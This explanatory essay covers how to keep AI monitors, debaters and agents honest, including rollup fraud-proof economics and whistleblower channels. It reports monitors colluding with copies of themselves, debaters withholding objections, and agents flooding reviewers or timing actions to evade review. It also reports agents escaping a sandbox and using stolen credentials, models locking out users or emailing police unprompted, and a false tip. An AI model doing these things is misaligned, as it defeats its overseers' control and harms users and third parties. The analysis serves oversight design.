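In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that designers can prevent collusion even among AI systems far more capable than people. He argued that collusion is harder when the systems are many and varied, have opposing goals, face limits on communication, and make one-off rather than repeated decisions, especially if a single defector can ruin the plan. He republished the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

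These are largely the same conditions that determine how large a bribe must be. Drexler adds that developers have practical reasons to choose the second set. They want different systems to propose and criticise answers, and they can run fixed models that keep no memory between problems. Any one critic might then be enough to disrupt a deception.

Sceptics reply that highly capable systems will find a way to cooperate if they would all gain by it, whatever their designers intended. They may not even need to communicate, if each can predict what the others will do. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without any agreement. But those programs interacted repeatedly, which Drexler's one-off decisions would rule out. His argument shows that good designs may exist, but an operator still has to find out whether a particular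 group of monitors has such a design.

Copies of one model are the clearest problem, because two copies given the same input will tend to give the same answer without communicating. If a model tends to keep quiet about some of the faults it sees, adding copies of it helps no more than adding monitors that all miss the same faults. It is safest to count all copies of a model as one checker. An untrusted monitor may even recognise a copy of itself and deliberately let the copy's harmful actions pass.

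Buying models from different developers may not give independent dispositions either. Most developers train on similar text with similar methods, and models from all six developers in the peer-preservation study protected other models. Drexler's case is more convincing for systems trained for opposing tasks than for general-purpose models from different developers.

### Debaters that spare each other

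Debate has only two participants, so it lacks the protection of many checkers, but its rules reward each participant for betraying the other. Whenever Bob wins by exposing a false claim, training makes him more likely to do so again. A habit of silence can survive only if Bob almost never tries objecting. If he objects once in a thousand debates, a training run of 100,000 debates gives about a hundred chances to reinforce objecting. If he objects once in a billion, he will probably never object during training. Researchers use the term "exploration hacking" for a model's deliberate avoidance of behaviour that training would reinforce.

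Buhl's safety case for debate would address this with evidence that the debaters could not have earned much more by arguing differently, but it only outlines ways to get that evidence. One rough test is to have another model write objections that Bob left out and see whether the judge would have rewarded them. If the judge would often have rewarded them, Bob is either holding back or not good enough.

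So far, training has tended to produce the opposite fault. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained attacked almost every solution, right or wrong. But those critics were pursuing the reward, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a model would act if it understood the training and had reasons to resist it.

### Scoring each monitor against the other

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, propose peer discipline, a reward scheme that compares AI agents' reports. In one example that closely fits oversight, two monitors examine a product, and both would like the company to release it. Half of all products are sound, and neither monitor sees a fault in them. The other half are faulty, and exactly one monitor sees the fault, with each equally likely to see it. The scheme gives each monitor a score that depends on both reports.

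| This monitor reports | Score if the other reports no fault | Score if the other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

A monitor that sees the fault knows that the other monitor has seen nothing. If the other is honest, reporting the fault earns 1 and hiding it earns 7/9. A monitor that sees nothing believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other has seen nothing either. Honesty then earns 5/9 on average, while a false alarm earns 1/3. The designer also cancels whatever the monitors would gain from a release and sets an unlimited penalty for disobeying the final decision. Honest reporting is then each monitor's best reply to an honest partner.

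Two monitors can still gain by colluding. If both always report no fault, each scores 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 if both are honest. Either could score 1 by breaking the agreement and reporting a fault, so the scheme, like the Prisoner's contract, depends on the participants being unable to make binding agreements. Copies with a shared habit of reporting no fault would need no agreement and would still score higher than honest monitors.

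Bergemann and colleagues call the scheme a benchmark. In its general form, it can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of. But the designer has to know what each type of agent believes about the others, and those beliefs have to differ between types. Rewards must also be free to give and have no upper limit. Training points meet these reward conditions more easily than money does, but nobody can know a model's beliefs about other models as the scheme requires.

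A related method needs less information. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had another model estimate how likely one participant's answer was given another participant's, then scored the answers with those estimates. Bergemann and colleagues report that training on these scores recovered most of the accuracy that a model had lost when researchers trained it to deceive.

Another of Bergemann and colleagues' schemes uses opposing biases. Suppose two agents estimate a number, and one wants the estimate to be 1 too high while the other wants it 1 too low. If the designer knows how the two biases are related, but not how large they are, it can tie each agent's reward to the gap between the estimates. In the only equilibrium, both estimates can come as close to the truth as the designer likes. This supports Drexler's preference for systems with opposing goals, but the scheme would not apply to two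 agents biased in the same direction.

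## Getting a challenge through before the deadline

A challenger who finds a fault and refuses every bribe still has to get the objection to the judge before the deadline. An attacker can try to exhaust the challenger's money or computing power, or can stop the challenger's messages from arriving. Rollup developers have studied both tactics closely because one missed deadline could cost their users billions of dollars.

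### Too many false results to answer

The halving procedure settles a dispute between one proposer and one challenger with little work. But in what engineers call an exhaustion attack, an attacker can open a thousand accounts and post a different false result from each. The attacker can make these results up, while the honest side has to rerun computations, pay transaction fees and often put up deposits to refute them. If the honest side lacks the resources to answer one of them by the deadline, that result may become final.

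Suppose each false result costs $1,000 to refute and the honest side has $500,000. An attacker that posts 501 false results will get one through. If each false result requires a $5,000 deposit, the attack costs about $2.5 million, which is a small price for control of a rollup that holds $1 billion. The honest side usually recovers its expenses from the losers' deposits, but only after the dispute ends.

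*Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post by a developer of the Cartesi rollup system, points out that an attacker can take everything the rollup holds by winning, so it may be willing to spend almost that much. The honest side gets none of that money if it wins.

Early dispute systems also made it hard for honest challengers to work together. A saboteur could submit the correct result and then lose on purpose by defending it badly, so every honest party had to fight its own dispute. Arbitrum and Cartesi now make each party commit at the start to a Merkle tree of the computation's intermediate states. Every later answer has to match the tree, so a saboteur can't give wrong answers. A saboteur can still stop responding, but anyone else can take over the defence, which lets strangers share the work without trusting each other.

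### Three ways to handle the flood

Optimism lets anyone answer any claim and runs all disputes at once, so they end within a fixed time. According to *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, this leaves the honest side with no real cost advantage, because it has to match every move the attacker makes.

Arbitrum's system, BoLD, also runs all disputes at once. A result wins when it has spent a total of seven days without a standing objection. Disputes go through three levels of detail, with deposits of 3,600, 555 and 79 ether. An attacker who posts ten false claims at one level can force the honest side to put up ten deposits at the next, each about a seventh of the size. Arbitrum calculates that, with fees included, an attacker spends $6.46 for every $1 the honest side spends. Raising that ratio to 1,000 would require an opening deposit of a million ether.

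Cartesi uses a tournament that pits rival results against each other, so most of the false ones eliminate one another. Against a million false results, the honest result has to survive only about 20 knockout rounds, because 2²⁰ is about a million. In Cartesi's first version, PRT, a match can last more than a week, because each side needs enough time on its clock to last through a week of blocked messages. In the later version, Dave, each side gets ten hours per match, and a result drops out only after 21 losses. An attacker who can block messages for a week in total can't make an honest party lose that many times.

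*The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, by Cartesi's developers, compares how these systems perform against an attacker willing to lose a million ether, worth about $2 billion in April 2025.

| System | Deposit (ether) | Honest side's expenses (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.08 | 1,000,000 | 1 week |
| Arbitrum's BoLD | 3,600 | 150,000 | 1 week |
| Cartesi's PRT | 1 | 1 | 20 weeks |
| Cartesi's Dave | 3 | 7 | 3 weeks |

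The three-week delay given for Dave looks optimistic. The same post's detailed estimates show nearly five weeks for the standard version at this scale. Three weeks matches a faster variant that the developers had not yet fully studied.

Writing on Arbitrum's research forum, Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, calls the comparison unfair. Dave relies on a cryptographic proof for the last step of a dispute. BoLD could do the same, and would then need only one level of deposits. Suppose the attacker can spend T, each result requires a deposit of B, and each false result costs P to refute. The attacker can post T/B false results, so the honest side needs up to

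(T/B) × P + B,

where the last term is its own deposit. This total is lowest when B = √(T × P), and it then comes to 2√(T × P). Shoup puts P at about 1.3 ether. Against a million-ether attack, the best deposit is therefore about 1,140 ether, and the honest side needs about 2,300 ether instead of 150,000. Dave still needs far less, because its costs grow only with the logarithm of the attacker's budget.

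Dave's weakness is that an attacker can delay withdrawals cheaply. Shoup calculates that one false result with a deposit of 3 ether delays them by an extra 1.75 days, even if the attacker blocks no messages. Eight false results bring the total to 12 days. At 5 percent interest, the extra 1.75 days would cost users about 1.4 ether in an ordinary week, 24 ether if they delayed a single withdrawal of 100,000 ether, and over 200 ether if everyone were trying to leave at once. A 3-ether deposit may therefore discourage casual vandalism but not an attack timed to delay a large withdrawal.

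Shoup also suggests a hybrid. Once about ten false results arrive, the honest side stops disputing them and produces one cryptographic proof covering the whole hour of transactions, so it never needs more than about 1.8 ether. Routinely proving every hour's results could cost $14 million a year. Teixeira objects to such hybrids because somebody must keep enough computing power available to produce the proofs, even if no attack ever comes.

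Teixeira counts honest resources instead of honest people because the costs differ this much. One person with ten ether could defeat the million-ether attack on Dave. Defending the version of BoLD in the table would take 15,000 such people, who would have to pool their money before time ran out. *BoLD* (2024), the paper that introduced the protocol, requires a good dispute system to let honest parties pool resources and to make attackers spend much more than defenders. Arbitrum provides a contract that lets strangers combine their deposits. A designer still has to find out who would contribute and how quickly.

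### Why the window lasts about a week

Making disputes faster doesn't necessarily make a shorter window safe. Teixeira argues that an attacker who can block messages for the whole window wins whether the challenger needs to send one message or sixty. The usual seven days, a figure Arbitrum credits to Buterin, are an estimate of how long an attacker could control Ethereum before its users agreed to abandon the attacker's version of the chain.

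L2BEAT, an organisation that rates rollups, requires a challenge period of at least seven days for its Stage 1 rating. In *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, posted on an Ethereum research forum, L2BEAT asked developers to help justify that number or change it. SilentCicero, a contributor to the forum, thinks 24 hours may be enough to defeat censorship, but adds that a longer period gives developers time to repair software. The L2 Interop Working Group has considered one or two days for Stage 1 rollups. It cites Buterin's view that this may be acceptable for Stage 1, but that Stage 2 rollups, where trusted people have less power to intervene, should be more cautious.

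Arbitrum estimated in October 2024 that an extra week's wait would cost users $3.27 million in lost interest if they all tried to withdraw their $3.4 billion at once. A dispute that begins at the last moment can extend BoLD's wait from seven days to fourteen.

SilentCicero proposes shortening the window when nothing is wrong. Registered checkers report every 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. If they all report seeing no fault, the result becomes final. If any report is missing, the window grows, up to a maximum of seven days. An attacker who blocks a checker's messages therefore causes a delay instead of getting a false result through.

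Under the scheme, each checker would pay about $26,000 a year in fees at $3 per report, even if it reported only once an hour. Any checker can hold up the whole rollup by going quiet, so SilentCicero proposes that checkers who do so risk losing a deposit. An attacker could also use the register to find out whom to bribe.

### Bribing block producers

An attacker can keep a challenge out without taking over Ethereum, by paying the people who decide which transactions go into each block. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) models this as a bidding war. In each block, the challenger offers a fee for including its next move and the attacker offers a bribe for leaving it out. The higher bid wins, and only the winner pays.

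Suppose the challenger has a budget of D and must get N moves into T blocks. It can offer D/N in every block until it has won N times. To stop it, the attacker has to win at least T − N + 1 blocks, so the attacker needs a budget of

(T − N + 1) × D/N.

A week contains about 50,000 blocks, and a challenger in BoLD needs at most about 60 moves. The attacker therefore needs 832 times the challenger's budget to block the challenge. If the attacker can spend $10 billion, roughly what it could steal from Arbitrum, the challenger needs $12 million, or $200,000 per move.

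About 2 percent of block producers make the attack harder because they use standard software that takes the transactions with the highest fees. To crowd a challenge out of one of their blocks, the attacker has to fill nearly the whole block with better-paying transactions, which costs about 60 times as much as outbidding one transaction. Berger and colleagues calculate that these producers lower the challenger's required budget to $5.6 million. If about 20 producers could each insist on including a transaction, the challenger would need less than $1 million.

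By the same formula, the challenger would need about $84 million if the window were one day, or 7,200 blocks, and only $1.4 million if it could also prove its case in one move instead of 60. Simpler disputes therefore allow shorter windows against bribery, though they make no difference against an attacker who can block every message.

### What has happened on real rollups

Several large rollups now let anyone challenge a result. Optimism's main rollup, OP Mainnet, began allowing this in June 2024. Base followed in October, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*. Arbitrum One did the same in February 2025. L2BEAT still listed OP Mainnet as a Stage 1 optimistic rollup in July 2026.

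Other rollups have challenge systems that few parties can use. On one that L2BEAT described in September 2026, only 14 approved parties could challenge, and fewer than five of them were independent of the operator. On another, L2BEAT found that only the proposer could submit a fraud proof, so nobody else could challenge its work.

Real attacks seem to be rare, so there is little evidence of how a lone challenger would fare against a rich attacker. In the discussion below Shoup's note, one participant complained that the halving game is "really not happening". A blockchain records every dispute but not the motive behind it, so counting disputes would mix attempted thefts with tests and software errors. The best-documented incidents are flaws that auditors or developers found before anyone exploited them.

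The clearest failure came in August 2024, two months after OP Mainnet opened its system. Audits had found several flaws, and the Optimism Foundation switched to a fallback in which only a trusted proposer could post results. Mofi reports in *Upgrade Proposal #10* that nobody had exploited the flaws. One could have left an honest challenger too little time to submit a large piece of evidence, so that it lost its deposits even though the dispute as a whole ended correctly. Another let an attacker skip a waiting period and insert false evidence.

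Mofi's proposal scheduled the return of open challenges for 11 September. The switch cancelled all pending withdrawals, so a user who had started one six days earlier would wait 13 days in total. One commenter objected that if Optimism used the fallback often, users would mostly rely on the honesty of a security council, which open challenges are supposed to make unnecessary.

Later flaws could have defeated a challenger who had both time and money. Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes two in which the necessary evidence could be too large for Ethereum to accept. In one, an attacker could attach an enormous input to an operation that ignored it. The rollup would process the transaction, but a challenger would have to send the whole input to Ethereum to prove the result. The other flaw, which affected only test networks, arose because an Ethereum upgrade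 lowered the maximum transaction size. Nobody exploited either flaw. An attempt would have required about 300 ether in deposits, and the operators could have cancelled a wrongly decided dispute before any money left.

In April 2026, Celo fixed a related problem in which the party that posts its transaction data could have crafted the data to make correct proofs fail. A designer should therefore test whether the largest and slowest legitimate objection can get through the system, and repeat the test whenever the judge's platform changes.

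Most teams also keep a way to correct the dispute program's rulings. Arbitrum's proposal for BoLD, on the voting site Tally, adds two days after a ruling so that a security council can step in. This protects users if the program is faulty, but they then have to trust the council.

Base gave exhaustion as one reason for replacing its dispute system. Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026) dates the change to 28 May. Approved operators now normally recompute each result on secure hardware, which signs it. Anyone can overturn a false result with a cryptographic proof and collect the operator's deposit. A result supported by both the hardware's signature and a cryptographic proof can become final in one day. The one-day window is safe only if the hardware and the cryptographic software rarely fail on the same result, because a challenger may not get past a determined censor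 in that time.

### Actions that can't wait

A rollup can impose a challenge window because it controls when money leaves. An AI agent may send a payment, delete a database or email a customer list before any monitor has read the log. A correct objection then comes too late to stop the action, though it can help prevent the next incident.

Designers can often create time for a challenge. The system can hold payments for a day, or move deleted files to a folder that it empties after a month. The agent must not be able to release the payment or empty the folder itself. If an action can't be delayed or reversed, the lack of a challenge shouldn't count as approval, and a person or trusted model should approve the action beforehand. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 daily actions are of this kind, reviewing them at five minutes each takes 100 minutes a day, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000.

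A hold on an action has to last until somebody can stop the action. Suppose a monitor spots a fault in two minutes, but an alert sent at night waits eight hours for a reviewer. A one-hour hold then works during the day and fails at night, and an agent that can choose when to act will act at night. If an alert automatically extends the hold until the reviewer has ruled, one hour is enough, but every false alarm at night will delay work until morning.

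An agent could also overwhelm its reviewers with flags. Suppose they can review 100 flagged actions a day, and the agent produces 999 that look odd but are harmless, along with one that is harmful. If the reviewers choose at random and the system releases the rest at the end of the day, the harmful action has a 90 percent chance of going through unreviewed. If the system keeps the rest on hold, the harmful action can't go through unreviewed, but useful work is delayed. Deposits can't deter an AI agent from doing this, so the operator might instead suspend the agent whenever, say, 20 flagged actions are waiting.

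Monitors also need a route to the reviewer that the agent can't touch. If alerts pass through software that the agent can edit, or through another copy of the agent, it may not matter how many monitors noticed the fault. SilentCicero's check-ins would help, because the system would release an action only after every monitor had checked in. A crashed or blocked monitor would then hold up the action instead of seeming to approve it. If nine monitors were each independently offline 1 percent of the time, this rule would delay nearly 9 percent of actions, so the operator would want backup monitors ready.

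## Building channels through which people and AI models report wrongdoing

Employees decide for themselves whether to report wrongdoing, so a company can't make each of them check in before an action goes ahead, as an operator can with monitors. While a rollup challenger who turns out to be right recovers its deposit and collects a reward, an employee who is right may lose their career, since the managers whose decision is in question often have the power to end it.

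Suppose an engineer who earns $500,000 a year finds that her company has falsified a safety test. If she reports it, she has a 50 percent chance of losing two years' pay, so reporting costs her $500,000 on average. If regulators act on one in five such reports, she would need a reward of $2.5 million for a successful report to break even. Few channels pay close to that, so most rely on people who will report at a loss.

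### Thirty people who reported

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries from 1978 to 2020. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers acted for apparently moral reasons, though usually not for those alone. At least a third also bore a grudge, and 27 percent had some financial motive.

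Between 57 and 67 percent of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and the careers of 43 to 57 percent suffered. These figures are ranges because some cases had missing information. Four whistleblowers received death threats. Only four (13 percent) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

At least 90 percent of those who reported wrongdoing were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives. Half reported inside their organisation first, but at least 83 percent eventually went to someone outside it. A large workforce evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will speak up quickly. The organisations had a median of about 38,000 employees, yet wrongdoing that was continuous and had a known end date typically lasted about three years.

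The sample includes only people who reported and whose reports succeeded, so it can't show what makes people report. Suppose 1,000 employees witness wrongdoing and 870 of them have strong moral convictions. If 10 percent of those 870 and 10 percent of the other 130 report it, 87 percent of those who report have strong convictions, even though convictions had no effect on who reported. To learn whether convictions matter, a researcher would also have to study the witnesses who stayed silent. Beri and Baker noted what they could find about silent colleagues, but the information was too incomplete to publish.

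Fame also distorts the figures. Anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, so the true share who report anonymously is probably well above 13 percent. Retaliation is more newsworthy than a quiet correction, which may inflate the retaliation rate. An earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, which Beri and Baker cite, gives some support to the finding about motives. The top three motives in that study were integrity, justice and altruism, although all 26 whistleblowers had filed lawsuits that could earn them a share of the money recovered. Half of them reported stress-related health problems.

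### Who exposes fraud and who keeps quiet

Starting from frauds instead of whistleblowers avoids part of this problem. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed about 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, pushed out or stripped of responsibilities. The study still leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

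Money appears to make a large difference to whether people report wrongdoing. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can collect a share of what it recovers. These rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. According to a review that Beri and Baker cite, experiments also suggest that rewards increase reporting, but their results conflict on whether payment weakens people's moral motives.

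*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared False Claims Act lawsuits under stronger and weaker financial incentives. Stronger incentives brought more lawsuits, and a larger share of them ended in a settlement. This is evidence against the common worry that rewards attract worthless claims, because the share should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted opportunists.

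Surveys can reach people who saw misconduct and kept quiet. In the 2013 *National Business Ethics Survey* by the Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, 41 percent of US workers had seen misconduct in the previous year. Of those, 37 percent did not report it. About a fifth of those who did report it said they had suffered retaliation.

If three witnesses each independently stayed silent 37 percent of the time, all three would stay silent only 5 percent of the time. But colleagues who answer to the same vindictive manager will probably stay silent together, just as similar monitors tend to miss the same faults. Most misconduct in such surveys is also fairly ordinary, and people may be much less willing to report a chief executive than a colleague who falsifies expenses.

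### Choices in designing a channel

The first choice is who receives the reports. An internal recipient knows the work and can fix a problem the same day, but may answer to the person who caused it. An outside regulator is more independent, but slower and less well informed. Whistleblowers often report internally first and go outside when nothing happens. A company can therefore let them choose where to report, and send any report that goes unanswered for, say, two weeks to a board committee or regulator, so that managers can't dispose of it by ignoring it.

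Anonymity makes retaliation harder, but the contents of a report can reveal who wrote it. If only five people attended a meeting, a description of it narrows the search to five. Beri and Baker recommend letting people report through a lawyer or an anonymous online platform. The platform should carry messages both ways, because an investigator who can't ask questions may have to drop a good report.

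*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) suggests another way to reduce the risk of speaking first. A trusted party holds each report and forwards it only when somebody else makes a matching one. Suppose three people witness a fault and decide independently whether to report it. If each has a 10 percent chance of reporting openly, the chance of at least one report is 27 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance of using the escrow, the chance of at least two reports, enough for them to be forwarded, is 50 percent. But the scheme needs two honest challengers, so a lone witness should be able to have the report released immediately.

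Rewards work best as a share of a large penalty. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions that result from their reports, and Beri and Baker suggest paying more in AI, where salaries are high and there are few employers. The engineer in the example would need a sanction of $8.3 million at 30 percent, or $25 million at 10 percent. The reward must stay below the sanction, or a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the profit, much as a proposer can profit by challenging itself. Offering a share of the fine also doesn't help when the danger breaks no law, because there is no fine to share.

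Protection from retaliation is usually a right to sue afterwards. A successful suit can restore a job or lost pay, but the employee first has to show that the report caused the dismissal, and an employer can nearly always give another reason. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They observe that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. Requiring the employer to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway makes such cases easier to win.

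Confidentiality agreements can silence people even after they leave. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, though this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Agreements should contain a plain exception for reports to regulators and other approved recipients, because even an unenforceable contract can frighten people who can't afford legal advice.

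A report also needs evidence. Nearly all the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and an office that hears from people who only suspect wrongdoing will have to investigate the rest itself. Copying files may break company rules or the law, and it gives an employer grounds to dismiss the reporter. It is safer for the reporter to say which records matter, and for the recipient to have the power to demand them and forbid anyone to delete them.

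Finally, whoever receives a report must be able to act on it. Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst and one of the 30 whistleblowers, first took evidence of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud to the SEC in 2000, but the fraud continued until 2008. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers, though many of the awards were for older tips, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Critics estimate that 30 to 50 people sift the tips, which would leave each of them with two or three new ones every working day. At that pace, staff can easily dismiss a subtle but true report along with the worthless ones.

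### The law in December 2026

California has a law written for AI developers, the European Union has extended a general law to them, and the US Congress has several proposals. The table compares the first two with the main federal bill. None of the three offers rewards.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive with the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Bill, introduced May 2025 |
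| Who it protects | Employees who handle the most serious safety risks | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law | Substantial and specific danger, or breaches of law |
| To whom | Managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities | The employer or a public authority, and in some cases the public | The employer, Congress or the Justice Department |

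SB 53 covers reports about dangers that break no rule only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. An employee who foresees a break-in at one other company may not meet that threshold. The law also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the reporter informed. The maximum penalty for breaking its safety rules is $1 million, so even a 30 percent share would pay a whistleblower only $300,000. With a one-in-five chance of success, the expected payment is $60,000, far less than the $500,000 that reporting costs the engineer in the example.

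The EU directive covers more people and puts more of the burden of proof on the employer. A whistleblower has to show only that they made a report and suffered harm. The harm is then presumed to be retaliation unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds for its actions. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. The directive protects reports of breaches, not of dangers in general, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach.

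In the United States, no single federal whistleblower law covers everyone. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, a standard long used for federal employees. Legisletter's bill-tracking entry, *S. 1792*, says that workers who suffer retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups in favour, but as of June 2026 the bill had been with a Senate committee since May 2025.

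Its supporters have also tried to pass similar protections in other bills. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons introduced nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. A draft of the broader Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues think these proposals get most things right, including a ban on clauses that force disputes into private arbitration, but leave significant gaps. Koch, one of the group, helps AI whistleblowers professionally.

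Two broader bills could also help. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced an October 2026 House bill that would protect people who expose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, presumably including most AI developers. Another bill would protect contractors' employees from retaliation ordered by a federal official. The Senate passed it in May, and Newsroom America listed it for the House floor on 30 November.

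### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

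OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not make the details public (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

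The researchers deny acting outside their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says this communication was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

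Wang says OpenAI's reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter says that the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in chats with an outside safety researcher, according to later reporting in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). An employer may see this setting as an attempt to hide leaks, but many people use it to protect sensitive discussions. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

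Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The people still at OpenAI know only that three colleagues who worked on safety, two of them closely with outside organisations, lost their jobs for reasons the company won't specify. The letter says this has made former colleagues afraid to speak. If ten people witness a fault and each has a 20 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 89 percent. If fear lowers each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 40 percent, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

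Companies have secrets worth protecting, and a rule against dismissing anyone who talks to an outside evaluator would also protect employees who leak them. A better rule would state in advance what employees may share with which organisations. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for such a rule. An employer that wants to dismiss someone in a safety role could also be required to give written reasons and show its evidence to an independent reviewer, who could confirm a violation without publishing the secret.

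Getting a warning heard is a separate difficulty. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking it to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Their letter cites a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. If the report is right, the executives who ruled on the employees' objection had a deadline to meet.

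Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, takes the dismissals as evidence against self-regulation. The earlier warnings are stronger evidence for this, because the facts of the dismissals are still disputed. If the two employees could have taken their warning to an outside body with the power to pause the tests, the shipping date would have mattered less.

### How often AI models report wrongdoing

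An AI model that works through a company's files may see evidence that no employee has noticed. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model sometimes acted on such evidence without asking. When testers gave it access to a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and an instruction to take initiative, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the press and the police.

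Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, tested this more systematically across a range of staged cases of misconduct. They counted how often a model, without being told to, disclosed the misconduct to someone outside the conversation. The rate varied widely between model families and rose substantially when the prompt encouraged the model to act morally. It also depended on how complex the assigned task was and which other tools the model had. The rate in one set-up is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, and an operator can't treat a model's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

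Models also report harmless things. In 2025 Anthropic used Petri, an automated testing tool, to put 14 leading models in fictional organisations. Some tried to report their employers for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. They seemed to react to signs of a scandal, such as secret memos and complicit bosses, without working out whether anyone would be harmed.

A model can send a false report to the authorities without suspecting any wrongdoing. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. As Anderson explains in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In a separate incident, a model should have stopped before submitting forms on a government website, but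 it submitted them.

The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam. But Anthropic did not tell the police until 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). An investigator who took the tip seriously could have wasted weeks on it and raised a family's hopes. The incident is weak evidence about how well models judge wrongdoing, but it shows that a public tip line may receive reports from a model without anyone knowing where they came from.

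### Whether to give models a channel

The case for letting models report wrongdoing is partly that they read far more documents than any employee and don't risk a job or income by reporting. As companies hand more work to AI, fewer people will be in a position to notice wrongdoing. A manager who wants to falsify a safety test now needs help from several employees, any of whom might refuse or report it. If models do that work instead and can't raise a concern with anyone, this safeguard is lost.

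The strongest argument against opening these channels to AI models is that they could produce too many false alarms. Suppose a model carries out a million tasks a day, and 10 of them involve serious wrongdoing. If it reports all 10, along with 0.1 percent of the harmless tasks, it sends about 1,010 reports a day, and 99 percent of them are false. That is nearly 370,000 reports a year, about 15 times as many as the SEC receives. Each false report may accuse an innocent person, and copies of one model will tend to repeat the same mistake in thousands of places.

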